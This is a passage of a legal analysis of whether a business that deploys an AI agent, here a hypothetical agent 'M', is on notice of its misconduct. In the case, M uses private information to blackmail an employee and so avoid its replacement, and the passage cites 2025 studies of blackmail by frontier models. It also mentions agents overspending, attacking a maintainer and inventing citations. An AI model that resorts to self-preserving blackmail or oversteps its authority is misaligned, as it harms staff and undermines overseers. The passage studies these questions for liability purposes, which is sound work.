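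Herbosch's later work, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), is less helpful to the employee. He argues that the better able users are to make informed decisions about deployment, the more accountable they should be. He recommends negligence law for users who know a system's risks well and use it recklessly. His examples are a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. Both users know something about the product they are using. An operator that has only read about other companies' models falls somewhere between these users and one who knows nothing, and Herbosch doesn't say where.

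### How closely the injury must match the risk

Broad categories also matter to proximate cause, which Gabriel Weil addresses in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As Abungu reports it, Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if they couldn't have anticipated the specific harm. He thinks some AI failures are fairly predictable, but he regards complex alignment failures as a source of deep uncertainty, and M's threat would probably count as a complex alignment failure. His proposal, like Abungu's, concerns developers.

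In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024), a law professor at Drexel University, says that malfunctions and deliberate misuse are fairly easy to treat as foreseeable. Alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals other than those people gave it, are harder because experts constantly warn of them, yet it is very difficult to foresee which one will occur. She therefore wants courts to describe the risk in general terms. She reasons that AI companies know the problem is inherent in their technology and sell it anyway, and that if courts required more specific foresight, "AI companies and users" could use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether.

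Lior is more useful to the employee than Weil or Abungu because she mentions users. She also says that both users and creators of AI should consider its catastrophic risks. But the law permits the approach she recommends without requiring it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts. Lior also wrote before the 2025 studies, when the evidence for her premise was largely expert warnings.

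Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty but argues that it can't divide the blame between a developer and a user. Yao would have courts read the agent's log to see whether a chain of subgoals connects the harmful step to the user's task. If the agent instead pursued a new aim, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job for private purposes. In that case the user would not be liable for the agent's act, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. A threat meant to prevent M's replacement had little to do with booking collections, so it looks like a frolic.

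Lior reaches the opposite result. She argues that an AI system exists only to carry out tasks, so it has no private purposes, and its principal should answer for everything it does, even when it is misaligned. She defines the principal as whoever could best control the system, which would increasingly be the operator as agents became common. If a court accepted that view, the employee might not need to prove notice, because an employer is liable for its workers' acts even when it isn't at fault itself.

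Even under Yao's scheme, the freight company could be liable for its own carelessness. Yao discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer, and makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. The freight company's liability would therefore depend partly on the disputed question of whether tests of other companies' models were a warning sign about M.

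### Makers and the knowledge of experts

None of these scholars explains why a freight company should know what AI researchers have published. The employee can argue that it should by relying on older rules that treat a business as knowing facts it may not have known.

The best known comes from *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973). Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He sued the insulation's makers but died before trial. The makers argued that nobody had established the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s, but medical reports on asbestos disease went back to the 1920s and 1930s. The federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict for Borel. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its product. The manufacturer must also test what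 it sells and keep up with scientific discoveries, which the law presumes it knows.

*Borel* resembles the employee's argument because the medical reports concerned asbestos dust in general, and Borel didn't need a separate study of each defendant's brand. But every brand contained the same mineral, and whether language models share anything comparable is disputed. The holding also rests on the maker's position as an expert in its own product, and Borel's employers were not defendants. The case therefore supports charging M's developer with knowledge of the studies but doesn't extend to a haulier that bought access to M.

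European law has a similar rule. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product came onto the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The directive's recitals define this standard as the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. Member states have some freedom to remove this defence.

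The word "accessible" comes from a 1997 judgment of the European Court of Justice on the previous directive. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, contrasted widely circulated research with a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. *Agentic Misalignment*, by contrast, was free, in English and widely covered in the technology press. M's developer couldn't rely on the defence merely because it had never read the study.

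The directive doesn't help the employee against the freight company. It applies to manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain, and it counts a business that substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer. A company that only writes instructions for M probably wouldn't meet that test. She could still sue M's developer if M fell under the new rules, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm.

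### Employers and the knowledge of their industry

Other rules apply to people who use dangerous things that someone else made, which is closer to the freight company's position. In the English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a tool setter died of scrotal cancer after years of leaning over oily machines for his work, which soaked his clothes in oil. The factory's doctor knew of the risk but had not warned the men or arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick held the employer liable, saying that where knowledge is developing, an employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it".

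Like the freight company, the employer in *Stokes* was using other people's products, and the victim was one of its own workers. The AI research of 2025 was also developing knowledge in the judge's sense. But the worker in *Stokes* had a stronger case than the freight company's employee, because the factory doctor actually knew of the danger. The judge also said that an employer may follow a recognised practice that has long caused no harm, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. The UK Supreme Court applied this in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), allowing most employers in a dispute over factory noise to rely on an official code. The freight company would have trouble using that defence, because giving an agent unsupervised access to a company's mail is too new to be a long-established practice.

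In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A hazard counts as recognised if either the employer or its industry recognises it. *National Realty* (1973) concerned a foreman who died when the loader he was riding overturned. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said a hazard can be recognised even if the employer didn't know about it, because the standard is the common knowledge of safety experts familiar with the industry or activity. The court still cancelled the penalty because the government hadn't shown what feasible steps the company should have taken.

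Of these rules, this one comes closest to class-wide notice for operators, but its effect depends on which industry's experts count. Few experts in road haulage may have heard of blackmail by AI agents in 2025, but experts in running AI agents certainly had. The court referred to an "activity", which could include running AI agents.

A later case shows how knowledge of some members of a class can extend to others. In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Orlando. The government cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers both to Tilikum and to its other killer whales. The same appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, relying partly on the company's own records of earlier incidents. SeaWorld couldn't limit the hazard to Tilikum. But it had long experience with its other whales, while the freight company had no comparable experience with M or any other agent.

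The employee couldn't sue under the general duty clause, because a government agency enforces it and the Act leaves employers' ordinary liability unchanged. A breakdown after a threatening email also may not count as serious physical harm. She could use the clause only as an analogy, to show that American law already requires some employers to know what others in their industry know.

### The freight company and the weakest premise

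These authorities give the employee good support for the first step of the argument. Misuse of confidential information to protect an agent's position is a narrow enough category to match her injury, and she doesn't need to show that anyone foresaw the particular messages M found. *Stokes* also gives her a respectable, though foreign, basis for the third step. The freight company could reply that hauliers don't read research on AI, but Abungu's point about custom implies that a whole industry can be careless.

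The weakest premise is the fourth, which applies findings about the models that researchers tested to one they didn't. The legal rules do little to support it, because they settle who must know something, and in each case the knowledge already covered the thing that caused the injury, whether asbestos dust, machine oil or killer whales. The employee must persuade a court that "frontier model" is the same sort of category. Her best evidence is that models trained separately by seven American and Chinese developers all leaked files. The company's best answer is that blackmail rates varied widely between models, even allowing for changes to the scenario, so a buyer who knew only those rates would have had very little idea where M's would fall.

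How much this weakness matters depends on the precaution she says the company should have taken. The studies can't show that M's risk reached the 1 per cent a year that would justify having a person approve its messages to staff. But suppose the precaution is an instruction never to use anyone's private affairs as leverage, which takes $50 worth of a manager's time to add. If it prevents three in five such $500,000 injuries, roughly the reduction that Lynch and colleagues measured, it is worth adding once the yearly chance of an injury exceeds about 1 in 6,000. A court could more easily accept that findings about other models should have raised the company's estimate of the risk to that level. The argument for class-wide notice is therefore much stronger against an operator that took no precautions than against one that took the cheap ones but whose model still caused an injury.

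## The case that notice must concern the model in use

The freight company's best defence is to argue that findings about the tested models are weak evidence about M. M's developer chose its own training data, gave M its own safety training and released it at a different time from any model in the 2025 studies. Two models that write equally fluent emails may have learned quite different behaviour. On this view, a finding that Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmails a fictional executive concerns that model, much as a crash report on one make of lorry concerns that make. A haulier who runs another make learns something about lorries from the report, but not enough to make a reasonable haulier take its own lorries off the road.

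The defence also depends on who can find out what M will do. The freight company can't inspect M's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine M's output, and it would learn nothing from them if it could. It never saw the training data either. M's developer had the weights and the data, along with the staff and equipment to test M thoroughly, so the company could reasonably leave the testing to the developer.

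People who take this view accept that an operator can be on notice, but they require some link between M and a model that misbehaved. Threats that M made in a trial run, or that its system card reported, could give notice. The freight company might also have had notice if M's developer had built M by further training one of the sixteen models in *Agentic Misalignment*. American courts already require such a link from plaintiffs who want to tell a jury about other accidents.

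### Other accidents as evidence of notice

People who sue over a dangerous product often want the jury to hear that it has hurt others. Boone, in *Other Similar Incidents Evidence in Products Liability Litigation*, writes that few things strengthen a plaintiff's case as much as evidence that the defendant was on notice, so a good defence lawyer will make every effort to keep it out. Defence lawyers usually rely on the rule of *substantial similarity*. In California, according to Boyer (2026), the other accidents must be similar to the plaintiff's and have happened under substantially the same circumstances.

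A judge applies the rule more or less strictly depending on what the plaintiff wants to prove. If she uses earlier accidents to prove that the product is defective, they must match hers closely, because the jury may decide the whole case on them. If she uses them only to prove that the defendant had a warning, a looser match is often enough. Boyer notes that judges can then admit large groups of evidence that the stricter standard would exclude.

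*Pukt et al v. Nexgrill Industries, Inc* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows the difference between proof of a defect and proof of notice. Joseph Pukt's family gave him a gas grill for Father's Day in 2005. The maker recalled the model that September because the fuel hose could touch the firebox and melt. In 2012 the Pukts' grill caught fire and badly damaged their house. They wanted the jury to see reports on 181 grills of the same model that customers had returned after fires. Because the reports gave no causes, the judge refused to admit them as proof of a defect, but he admitted them as proof of notice. For that purpose, he said, an earlier accident need only be "of a kind which should have served to warn the defendant".

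The Pukts also had evidence of fires in another grill from the same maker and series. The maker had recalled that model too, because its hose ran too close to the firebox. The judge excluded those fires because the other grill was bigger and had a different design and firebox. But the Pukts had offered them to prove that the maker tested its grills badly, so the looser standard for notice didn't apply, which limits how much the ruling helps the freight company.

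*Godfrey v. Precision* (2010), decided by Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal, is closer to the employee's problem because it involved different makers. Two men survived the crash of a small aircraft and blamed its carburettor. They sued Teledyne, which made the engine, and Precision, which made the carburettor. To show that Teledyne had notice, they told the jury about more than 100 problems with other aircraft engines. Most involved a larger engine from a competitor, with a different carburettor. Their expert testified that the engines were similar and that the carburettors shared the same defects. The appeal court held that this wasn't enough and that Teledyne should have a new trial.

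The court added that the evidence could have failed even if every incident had involved Teledyne's own engine. Some reports mentioned only carbon build-up, which could come from either the alleged defect or neglected oil changes. A failure caused by neglected oil changes would not have alerted Teledyne to a faulty carburettor. That is stricter than the New Hampshire ruling, where 181 unexplained fires counted as a warning.

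Judge Sawaya dissented. He would have relaxed the rule because the plaintiffs offered the evidence only to prove notice, and let the jury decide how much weight the differences deserved. He pointed out that much of the disputed evidence concerned Precision's own carburettors and was offered against Precision. But he still required a plaintiff who relies on different models to show that they are substantially similar and fail under similar circumstances. The employee in the freight case would have to show the same, even under this relaxed rule.

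The rule controls what a jury may hear about other accidents. It doesn't define what a careful business ought to read, so she could offer *Agentic Misalignment* as a publication that a reasonable operator would have known about, and a court might not apply the rule. If the court did apply it, she would have to explain how M resembled the models in the study.

### What "similar" would mean for two language models

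In a case about the crash of an Otter, a small aircraft, the plaintiffs blamed an engine shaft and wanted to use five other accidents and incidents to prove negligence or a design defect. A federal court in Alaska compared those events with the crash in detail. Mondaq's *Alaska Federal Court Excludes Evidence of Not Substantially Similar Events* lists some of the factors the court considered, and each has a rough counterpart for language models.

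| Factor in the aircraft case | Counterpart for language models | M compared with the models in *Agentic Misalignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Model of engine | The trained model and its version | Different |
| Model of the shaft that allegedly failed | Whatever in a model's training leads to blackmail | Unknown |
| Condition of the aircraft | Instructions, tools and permissions | Similar: each could read and send company email |
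| Pilot's experience | Human supervision | Similar: nobody approved the messages |
| Phase of flight | Stage of the work | Similar: each had just learned of its replacement |

The employee's case is strong on the circumstances but weak on the product. Her hardest problem is finding an equivalent of the shaft. The Pukts could point to a hose and the Florida plaintiffs to a carburettor, but nobody can yet examine two language models and find the part that produces threats. The same conduct also does not prove the same cause. In the 2025 tests, for example, models gave different reasons for blackmail. A lawyer for the freight company could compare this to carbon build-up, a single symptom with several possible causes.

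The company can't show that M is different, either, but it may not have to. Florida law, for example, puts the burden of proving similarity on whoever offers the evidence. That is hard on the employee, who has no access to M's training records. It would be fairer to make whoever has the records produce them, but M's developer has them, and the employee is suing the freight company.

Defendants can push the demand for similarity too far. In *John Deere Co. v. May*, a Texas case about a bulldozer that shifted itself from neutral into reverse, the makers argued that the other bulldozers had to be the same model, with similar adjustment and wear. By that standard, a report about last month's version of M would give no notice about this month's. *Substantial-Similarity Doctrine* (2011), a law review article, criticises judges who treat a difference of model as an automatic ground for exclusion.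 In its example, a manufacturer claims that nobody climbs on its product. The injured plaintiff has evidence that other people did, but the judge excludes it because they climbed on a different model. The difference in model is irrelevant to the dispute, which is about how people behave around such machines.

The criticism is sound, but it helps the employee only where the difference between models is irrelevant. The dispute in her case is about how the product itself behaves, and a difference in training might well affect that.

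### Relying on the developer

Courts have sometimes excused a business that bought a dangerous product from a reputable supplier. In the English case *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip of metal flew off a tool and injured a fitter's eye because the toolmaker had made the steel too hard. The House of Lords held that his employer wasn't liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable source and couldn't have discovered the fault by ordinary inspection. The freight company could argue that M's tendency to threaten people was a hidden fault of the same kind.

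The precedent in *Davie* is weaker than it sounds. In 1969 Parliament made employers liable to injured employees for defects in work equipment that were a third party's fault. The employer in *Davie* had also only supplied a tool for its ordinary use, whereas the freight company decided which mailboxes M could read and whether anyone would check its messages. Relying on the developer may excuse the company's ignorance of what M was like, but it doesn't excuse the company's own decisions about access and checking.

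The best reply is that reliance stops being reasonable once the buyer has cause for doubt. In American law, a shop that sells another company's product generally needn't test it for hidden dangers unless the shop knows, or has reason to know, that the product may have one. Yao describes a similar limit for professionals who rely on specialists. A doctor who takes advice from a radiologist, for example, must still exercise independent judgment and question advice that is unclear or plainly wrong. If the specialist hid how uncertain the advice was, responsibility moves back to the specialist.

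Yao applies this to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge criticised the lawyers for filing the brief and for continuing to defend the citations after others had questioned whether the cases existed. The lawyers in *Mata* relied on a model's output, while the freight company relied on the developer's account of its model, but the same limit seems sensible for both.

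This leaves open what counts as a reason for doubt. If newspaper reports about other companies' models count, the freight company could rely on its vendor only until it read one, or until a reasonable company would have. If only information about M counts, the company could keep relying on its vendor after reading every study published in 2025. Whether the company could rely on its vendor therefore depends on what counts as notice, so reliance can't settle that dispute.

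### Rane's paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues more generally for leaving foresight to developers, because people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour. Developers could predict it with enough time and resources, but they currently have the least incentive to try. Rane concludes that ordinary people, including consumers, shouldn't be responsible for foreseeing what an AI system will do, and that how foreseeable AI harms are depends largely on how diligently developers investigate their own systems.

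Rane first argues that people can usually guess what another person will do because they share a biology and a good deal of experience. The same guesswork misleads them when they deal with AI. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, for instance, Claude stocked tungsten cubes, which no human shopkeeper would have done. Training can make the problem worse. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The raters catch obvious errors, so the errors that remain tend to be plausible.

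The article's best support for model-specific notice is its claim that "every AI system is different" because training usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them to fit the data. The only way to find out what a model has learned is therefore to test it. Rane compares the information that developers should publish to nutrition labels, which vary between brands of the same food. On that reasoning, the freight company could not have relied on another model's label in place of M's.

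Tests of other developers' models still provide evidence about the model in use. If every model tested shows a behaviour, a company has reason to expect it in an untested model, though it can't tell how often it will occur. The company therefore needs to show why this inference fails for blackmail. It isn't enough that each model's training starts from different random numbers, because developers also train their models on much the same kinds of text and for much the same kinds of work.

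Rane's proposals are also less favourable to operators than the argument about consumers suggests. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and people "creating and using" models would have to produce evidence to the contrary. Courts would also presume that nobody should use AI for decisions with a significant chance of harming people. In an example about hiring software, the company that buys the tool shares responsibility for making sure that its staff don't credit the tool with human judgment. It might warn them, train them or have a person review the same applications. The freight company took none of these steps. As a business that gave an agent its correspondence, it is more like the buyer of the hiring software than a consumer chatting with a bot.

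Anthropic's system card reported the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, so Rane's article is wrong to say that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. Some developers tell the public a good deal, and the gap in knowledge is therefore narrower than the article assumes, though it may be as wide as Rane describes for a model like M.

The article makes a good case for blaming M's developer. It does much less to show that the freight company was blameless.

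### Who pays, and how much

Another objection to class-wide notice is that it warns everyone equally, and Yao points out that general foreseeability can't divide the blame. If the 2025 studies gave notice about every frontier model, they gave it to M's developer, the freight company and any software firm between them. A court would still need some other way to decide who should pay.

Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Anyone might have foreseen that an agent would overspend, but a court couldn't decide from that alone whether the loss belongs to him or to a company that supplied the agent. Yao would look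 at the particular product and how Heyneman used it, asking whether the system had a spending cap or a confirmation step and whether he had knowingly given it authority to make payments.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't defeat the employee's claim. Courts decide whether a defendant was careless before they decide its share of the blame, and juries are used to dividing blame roughly. In 2025 a Florida jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot, assigning 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Rane nonetheless treats the verdict as a rejection of Tesla's attempt to blame the driver.

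Suppose a jury found M's developer 80 per cent responsible for the employee's $500,000 loss and the freight company 20 per cent. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the company would owe $100,000. The company's lack of information about M would have reduced its share but not eliminated it.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the difficulty of dividing fault. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, they argue that human and machine contributions to an agent's work can become too entangled to separate. They would therefore replace the search for causes with strict liability for enterprises or with no-fault compensation schemes for victims. Under such a scheme, the employee wouldn't need to prove notice of any kind.

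### Descriptions that fit everything

The warning "an AI agent may do something harmful" covers every harm an agent could cause, so an operator who hears it doesn't know what to guard against. Georgia's Supreme Court objected to comparable vagueness in *Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. Crosby*, a 2001 tyre case. It rejected a scale of similarity that ran from identical occurrences to barely similar ones, because almost any earlier occurrence would be admissible under that scale.

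The employee can answer this objection about the harm, since misuse of private information is narrow enough that an operator would know what to watch for. She has more trouble answering it about the product. If tests on sixteen models gave notice about M, it's unclear whether they also gave notice about a small model that sorts parcels. She could limit the class to models that can read a mailbox and write a convincing threat, but that would define the class by what a model can do, when the dispute is about what M was inclined to do.

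The freight company could also point out that a business using Claude Opus 4 couldn't have defended itself by citing o4-mini's low blackmail rate. It may fairly ask why bad results should carry over from one developer's model to another's when good results don't.

Someone who learns that several kinds of mushroom in a wood are poisonous should be wary of an unfamiliar kind, and finding one edible kind doesn't make the rest safe. But being wary takes a walker very little effort, and more burdensome precautions need better evidence.

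### Judging with hindsight

English law warns against blaming people for failing to guard against a danger they learned of only afterwards. In 1947, Albert Roe and Cecil Woolley had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession did not generally appreciate that danger until a textbook drew attention to it in 1951. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims.

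*Roe* helps the freight company by excluding research that appeared after M's threat, and it also supports a subtler argument. By mid-2025 an office manager who followed AI news could have read that models invent facts, absorb prejudice from their training data, obey instructions hidden in web pages and lie about finished work. Blackmail was one warning among many, and it stands out now because M did it and the employee's lawyer will have chosen the study that matches.

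The employee can use *Roe* as well. Denning said that a hospital which continued the practice after the warning could not complain if a court found it negligent. The textbook had supplied the missing knowledge, and *Agentic Misalignment* arguably did the same for operators in June 2025. Any glass ampoule might crack, so a hospital couldn't have ignored the textbook because it used another manufacturer's ampoules. But doctors could generalise so confidently because they understood how the harm happened, and researchers don't yet understand blackmail by language models that well.

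### The freight company under this position

If the court requires notice about M, the employee will probably lose her claim that the company should have expected blackmail. Neither M's system card nor its earlier conduct gave any warning, and the manager had no report about a related model. The employee could still argue that the company was careless to let any agent write to staff unchecked, but a claim based on the risk of ordinary mistakes might fail at proximate cause.

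The result could be reversed if the developer had made M by further training Qwen3-235B, one of the models in *Agentic Misalignment*, and had said so in its sales material. The employee could then show a common origin as well as similar circumstances, and under the looser test for notice a judge might well let the jury hear about the study. The company could reply that the further training had changed M's behaviour, but it would need evidence of this from the developer.

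Suppose instead that M had no connection with any tested model, but the manager had read about the study and emailed a colleague, "Could ours do this?" The company could still say that it had no information about M, but it would find it much harder to say that it had simply trusted its vendor, because the email would show that the manager had doubts and let M keep running.

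## The case that the studies oblige operators to ask and test

Under the third position, the freight company had to try to answer the manager's emailed question, "Could ours do this?" Tests on other companies' models couldn't show what M would do, but they gave a reasonable operator enough reason to investigate, and a court should treat the company as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have shown.

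On this view, the employee has to prove only that the studies' findings made an inexpensive check of M worth doing, whereas class-wide notice would require her to prove that frontier models in general are prone to blackmail.

### Inquiry notice in disputes over land

Inquiry notice comes mainly from property law. A buyer who records a deed can often take land free of an earlier unrecorded mortgage if the buyer acted in good faith. Courts had to decide how to treat buyers who had heard something about such a mortgage. In 1857, New York's highest court heard a case about a buyer who had known enough to inquire about a mortgage, and had inquired but found nothing, although the mortgage existed. The mortgage holder argued that the law should presume that a proper inquiry succeeds.

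Judge Selden rejected that argument in *Williamson v. Brown*. A buyer with such information is presumed either to have inquired and learned the truth, or to have been too careless to count as a buyer in good faith. The buyer can rebut the presumption by proving that he inquired diligently and still found nothing.

One of the English cases that Selden discussed closely resembles the employee's problem. London brewers commonly lent money to the publicans they supplied and held the publicans' title deeds as security. A wine merchant named Boulnois took a mortgage from a publican. He knew of this custom and knew that the publican owed his brewer money, but he didn't ask the brewer whether it held the deeds. It did, and the court gave the brewer's claim priority. Because Boulnois knew what brewers generally did, he was obliged to ask what this brewer had done. The employee could make the same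 argument against a company that knew what several developers' models had done in tests but never asked about M.

The analogy has limits. Boulnois knew of a particular debt, and the dispute was over which creditor came first, not compensation for an injury. He could also have settled the matter with one question, because a brewer either holds a publican's deeds or doesn't. One test might not settle how M behaves, because it might threaten someone in one trial and behave perfectly in the next ten.

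Some courts count a failure to inquire against a person even when inquiring would not have helped. In 2019 the Texas Supreme Court considered an investor who had taken his money out of a Ponzi scheme after he had reason to be suspicious. A jury had found that an investigation would have been futile, but the court held that he couldn't claim good faith without having investigated. Under that rule, the freight company's failure to test M would be decisive even if M would have passed.

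### Inquiry as part of reasonable care

In injury cases, "inquiry notice" appears mostly in arguments that a plaintiff sued too late, because the time limit may start once she has reason to investigate. Courts seldom need the phrase to decide whether a defendant was careless, since the ordinary standard of care already covers what the defendant should have found out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the summary quoted above, says that a person "should know" a fact if a reasonably prudent person would have learned it while performing a duty to another. For example, a shopkeeper must look for spills, and an employer should check the past of a caretaker who will hold the keys to people's flats.

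The employee would therefore argue that the company was careless not to check M, that a check would have revealed the danger, and that a reasonable company that saw the result would have changed how it used M and so prevented her injury. Every step after the first concerns factual causation, and these steps lead to the New York rule, not the Texas one. If M would have passed any sensible test, the failure to test it didn't injure her.

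The two routes put the burden of proof on different parties. The land buyer had to show that he had inquired diligently and found nothing, whereas a negligence plaintiff ordinarily has to prove causation. If nobody tested M, she must prove what a test would have shown. Her expert could test M now, but only if the developer still offers the same version.

California's Supreme Court eased a similar difficulty in *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001). A shopper had slipped on spilled milk and couldn't show how long it had been there. The court held that if a shop hasn't inspected the spot within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that the spill was there long enough for the staff to find it. A judge might allow a similar inference against an operator that never tested its agent. That inference would be weaker, though, because the published blackmail rates range from 1 to 96 per cent and a jury would have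 little basis for guessing M's rate.

### What people who use AI can be expected to do

The legal-affairs site Lawfare describes negligence claims against users of AI as claims about the careless use of pretrained systems. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines the harder question of what careful use involves. It covers decision-assistance tools, which make recommendations that a person then acts on. M acts for itself, but much of the analysis still applies.

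Negligence law can't require the impossible. Suppose a diagnostic tool indicates that a patient has a rare disease that the doctor missed. The doctor may have no sound basis for believing the tool or for overruling it, since it is useful because it finds patterns that doctors can't. Selbst concludes that whether she acted reasonably must depend on the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was sound, blaming her for an error that no human could detect would amount to strict liability.

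On that reasoning, the freight company's most important decision was to put M to work with the access it had. The company's position is worse than the doctor's in one respect, because a person can recognise a threatening email at a glance. Selbst makes the same distinction with a drone that its trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it strayed out, they switched it off and carried it back to the centre, so it learned that leaving the circle was the quickest way to the centre. If the software had been instructing a person with a joystick, that person would have seen that the instruction to leave made no sense.

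The article also explains why agents call for more inquiry than the tools of 2020 did. When the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts, it was still playing Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been a different kind of unpredictability, and Selbst thought single-purpose systems posed no realistic risk of it. M's threat is much closer to the bomb threat than to the strange move. Unlike a company that buys a diagnostic tool, one that buys a general-purpose agent doesn't know roughly what kinds of mistake to expect, so it has more reason to find out.

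In 2020 it was unsettled whether the law requires users to find out. Selbst asked whether a doctor should be liable if hackers had made her software read a malignant mole as benign, and found no clear standard for what she had to know or investigate. He thought standards might develop as people catalogued AI errors, but doubted this would happen without outside intervention, because companies keep their failures secret, systems behave differently in different settings, and the technology changes faster than the law. The 2025 studies reduced the secrecy considerably, because outsiders tested several companies' models and published the results. The other two problems remain, and they are reasons to test the current version of M in something like the freight office rather than rely on anyone's general findings.

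### Questions, trials and limits on access

Courts can use published guidance to determine what reasonable care requires. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which Selbst discusses, a federal appeals court held that a hotel group had fair notice of the data security required of it. The Federal Trade Commission had already published a guidebook and brought complaints against other companies. The notice in that case concerned a legal standard rather than a danger, but a court could use the recommendations in *Agentic Misalignment* in much the same way to decide what a careful operator would do.

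The freight company could have begun by writing to its vendor to ask whether anyone had tested M for blackmail or leaking after receiving information that it would be replaced, what instructions and tools M had in those tests, how often it misbehaved, and which model the developer had built it from. The company should also have asked to be told about new versions. Rane would require developers to produce tests by independent third parties that represent the full range of actual uses, and would require a new review before anyone put an approved model to a different use. A buyer can ask for both before any law requires them.

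Next, the company could have run a public test on M, since Lynch and colleagues released the code for their scenarios. A hundred single-turn runs would probably cost little in model fees, and most of the expense would be the time of someone able to set them up and read the results. A better trial would use a copy of the freight office, with invented staff and secrets and an email announcing M's replacement.

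How much a trial reveals depends on its size. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model blackmails 12 per cent of the time, twenty runs have about a 92 per cent chance of exposing it. If the rate is 1 per cent, that chance falls to about 18 per cent, and the company would need roughly 300 runs to raise it to 95 per cent. What "a reasonable inquiry would have shown" therefore depends on how many runs a court thinks reasonable. Even a conscientious haulier would probably miss a slight tendency, though a handful of runs is enough to find a severe one.

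An operator can limit a model's access without any test results. M needed the mailboxes for bookings and invoices, but not employees' private correspondence or the messages in which managers discussed replacing it. It would also have been sensible to instruct M not to use anyone's private affairs as leverage, although the effect of such instructions varies between models.

Regulators around the world have turned almost by instinct to human approval, as Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. It suits acts that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. But people's attention fades. Selbst cites research on doctors who receive so many automatic warnings about drug interactions that they stop reading them. If a clerk at the freight company had to approve three hundred routine messages a day, the clerk might approve the threat with the rest. Negligence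 law rarely excuses momentary lapses, so the company could be liable for the clerk's. The company would do better to require approval only for unusual messages, such as those to its own staff, and let M confirm collections without approval.

Finally, the company should have kept logs of what M read, wrote and did, and had someone review them. After an injury, logs help a court work out what the agent did. They are also useful earlier, since a manager who found a menacing draft would have learned more about M from it than from all four cross-developer studies.

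### Which precautions are worth their cost

Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is due if its burden B is less than the probability of harm times the loss L. For an agent that misbehaves only under pressure, it helps to split that probability in two:

B < T × H × L

Here T is the chance that the triggering situation arises in a given year, and H is the chance that the agent acts harmfully if that situation arises. In the freight office, the trigger is that M learns of its replacement while it has damaging information about the person responsible.

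All the numbers that follow are invented. Let the loss be $2,000,000, for an injury more serious than the employee's. Let T be 1 in 1,000 and H be 0.5. The expected loss is then

0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $1,000 a year

Suppose limiting M's access to mailboxes costs $500 a year, a part-time reviewer for all outgoing mail costs $50,000, and either would remove the risk completely. The company should have limited the access, because $500 is less than the expected loss of $1,000. It had no duty to hire the reviewer. If T were only 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10 and the company would have had no duty to take either precaution.

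| Chance of the triggering situation in a year | Expected loss | $500 access limit alone | $50,000 reviewer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | Due | Due |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | Due | Not due |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | Not due | Not due |

H is the same in every row, so a change in T alone takes the company from owing both precautions to owing neither. The 2025 studies estimate H for the models they tested, but they provide almost no evidence about T because the researchers created the triggering situation in every run. The 96 per cent figure is an estimate of H, and a jury would also need an estimate of T.

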